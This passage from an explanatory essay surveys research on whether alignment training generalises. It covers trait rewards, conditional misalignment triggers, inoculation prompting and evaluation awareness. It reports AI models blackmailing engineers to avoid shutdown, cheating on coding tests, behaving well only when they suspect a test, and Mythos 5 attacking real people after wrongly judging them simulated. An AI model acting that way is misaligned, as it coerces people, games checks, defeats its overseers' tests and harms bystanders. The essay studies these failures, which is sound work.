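That seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but the two experiments used different documents and different later training. Anthropic's documents described the character of the assistant being tested, while OpenAI's were about assorted fictional AIs. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it could build on the documents' effect, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers to reasoning problems. The results also partly agree. The large reduction Anthropic reports was in blackmail, which was the only chat test where OpenAI's good-AI documents gave better results than its bad-AI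 ones. However, Anthropic also found improvements on its broader audit, while OpenAI's chat and agent tests showed no comparable improvement.

Training aimed at a specific failure can reach further than training on the test-like dilemmas did. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to design training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in multi-turn audits. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that worked only on one kind of prompt.

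### Rewarding good conduct

Developers can also teach values through reinforcement learning itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, did this at OpenAI with synthetic conversations covering 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations came from 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, and each had its own criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user wants to update hundreds of warehouse robots before an important visit, just to make their lights brighter. A good response proposes a safer workaround or a small trial, with a way to reverse it.

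These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation on standard data alone. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

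To make the tests less similar to the training data, the team restricted the added conversations to health. The resulting model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Some of these tests use programming problems that cannot be solved honestly, so any program that passes must have cheated. The score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A model whose added conversations excluded health and science also improved on health tests.

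Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the model had improved only because it saw more varied situations. They reused the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the 15 traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven. Varied prompts were therefore not enough without a reward for the right conduct.

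More frequent refusals explain at most part of the improvement. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when the team compared only cases where neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

It is harder to say how far these tests are from training. Coding without cheating looks nothing like giving medical advice, but both may depend on honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and hypothesise that a few broad traits influence behaviour across many tests, so training those traits should improve behaviour on many tests at once. Their evidence for such traits is modest. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between scores on two alignment tests was only 0.11, although a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation.

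The new behaviour also resisted some attempts to undo it. The team fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. Its score on questions about its goals and behaviour fell by 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.46 for a model without reinforcement learning. This comparison cannot separate the effect of rewarding good traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

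### Why reasons and variety might carry further

A demonstration shows a model what to do but not which feature of the situation made that action right. Suppose that in a training example, an agent discovers an engineer's affair in company emails and does not blackmail the engineer. The model could learn never to threaten people, never to mention affairs, or to be careful whenever a set of emails contains both a secret and a deadline. All three rules fit the example, just as many functions fit a set of training images with a pose missing.

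An explanation can narrow the choice of rules the model could learn. If the response adds that threatening someone to avoid being shut down would undermine legitimate oversight, the model has to learn to connect its action with coercion and oversight. The same considerations apply when an agent could delete a log or mislead an auditor, even without any emails or affairs. Varied examples also help, because they make the wrong rules fail. When good conduct appears in medicine, law and engineering, with and without tools, no superficial feature always accompanies it. Reversing the colours in one training environment does the same for the coloured digits.

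The best test of whether including reasons helps is Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of the two sets of about 30 million tokens. Both sets showed the assistant acting well in similar dilemmas, but misbehaviour was far lower after training on the set whose responses discussed ethics. A partial rerun with 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results. The responses may also have differed in general quality, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

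The reasons included in the training data also cannot fully explain the results. The 85-million-token dataset contained ethical discussion too, yet the advice data led to better results on the audit. The change of setting from acting to advising probably contributed. OpenAI's documents also gave reasons for the AI's choices, but their effect weakened as the test settings became less similar to the training settings.

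In the clearest comparison of more and less varied training data, Kutasov and colleagues kept ordinary harmful chat requests fixed but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. With these additions, misbehaviour in the agent dilemmas fell faster during reinforcement learning, by a small but statistically significant amount. If safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise, as Slutzky and colleagues argue, developers may need a great deal of such variety.

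A later assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging than these experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement does not come from a controlled comparison, and it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, because a method can improve the average score on an audit and still miss many situations.

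### How training can change one setting and leave others alone

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes one way alignment training can fail to carry over to new settings. A language model may act like a mixture of *policies*, or rules for choosing responses. Training can then change which policy the model uses in a given setting without changing the policies themselves.

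Suppose a model starts with three policies. The same questions can come with either of two formatting tags, A or B, but reinforcement learning uses only questions tagged A.

| | Before training | After training with tag A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of policy that is right only with A | 45% | 82% |
| Share of policy that is right only with B | 45% | 0% |
| Share of policy that is right with both | 10% | 18% |
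| Accuracy with A | 55% | 100% |
| Accuracy with B | 55% | 18% |

Training removes the policy that fails with A. The policy that is right only with A earns the same reward as the one that is right with both, so their ratio stays at 45 to 10. Accuracy with B falls sharply even though the questions are the same. In the paper's own experiment, reinforcement learning on either tag reduced performance on the other to zero. The researchers had deliberately built the mixture of policies by fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that natural failures may look different.

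In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern without directly building in the policies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment when used alone. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When the prompt asked it to put its answer in a Python template, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. Even with 90% insecure code, the rate stayed below 0.4% without the template and reached 25.0% with it.

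The chat examples taught the model to behave well in chat, but the insecure code still influenced its behaviour in anything that looked like a programming task. A subject can also trigger misaligned behaviour. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

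Additional training can remove most of the problem. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then trained it on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. Misaligned answers fell to 0.41% with the Python template, still about ten times the rate without the template. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed this remaining misalignment.

*Inoculation prompting*, which Anthropic has used in training its models, can also create such triggers. Developers add an instruction during training that makes bad behaviour seem permitted, so that the model has less reason to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely, under an instruction to give false answers. When they used the same instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if the training responses had come from another model, and 11.6% if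 GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, similar instructions with a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. Training on the model's own responses therefore narrowed the trigger but did not eliminate it.

### Training, tests and real use

Safety testing depends on a model behaving the same way in real use as in tests. This invariance is especially hard to cover with data. Developers can add prompts in Tajik or examples of tool calls, but they cannot train a model on situations outside training. They can only make training resemble real use, and a capable model may still notice differences, such as a fictional company whose emails happen to contain both a secret and a reason to exploit it. Behaving well only when a prompt looks like a test earns the same reward in training as behaving well everywhere, just as different policies were equally good with tag A.

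A low misalignment score can mislead testers if the model recognises the tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's measures of misalignment but had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's researchers responded by altering the model's internal activations to reduce this awareness. Comparing behaviour with and without such a change is a more direct test than counting bad actions of whether the model behaves the same when it is less aware of being tested. Sonnet 4.5's training on test-like dilemmas may have made the tests easier to recognise, though the low score alone cannot establish this.

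A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) found such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 by training a system to translate the model's activations into text. Written reasoning may become even less informative as models get better at solving problems without it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

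The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

Tests give weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test if it suspects one in most runs. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test runs, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time under those conditions. But if it suspects a test in 96% of the runs, only 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and at the same confidence level those 40 rule out only rates above about 7%. More runs of the same kind would help slowly, since only about one in 25 would be free of suspicion.

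A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it does not affect what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internal activity, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

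Interpreting AISI's figure also requires a matching figure for real use. If a model suspected a test just as often when working for actual users, its behaviour under suspicion would be representative. The model might still be dangerous, because believing it is being tested can lead it to behave worse.

During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend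 treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour under the same suspicion is less informative, because the model might act differently once it believed the consequences were real.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using prompts from real conversations. Sixteen of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 tests did this, and their model outperformed the comparison model on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. The larger gain may be inflated because the model recognized artificial tests, but real conversations may also have left less room for improvement. This method works less well for rare, high-stakes situations, where developers have few real examples and cannot safely let a model act on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)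 lists two related limitations of its risk assessment: models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.
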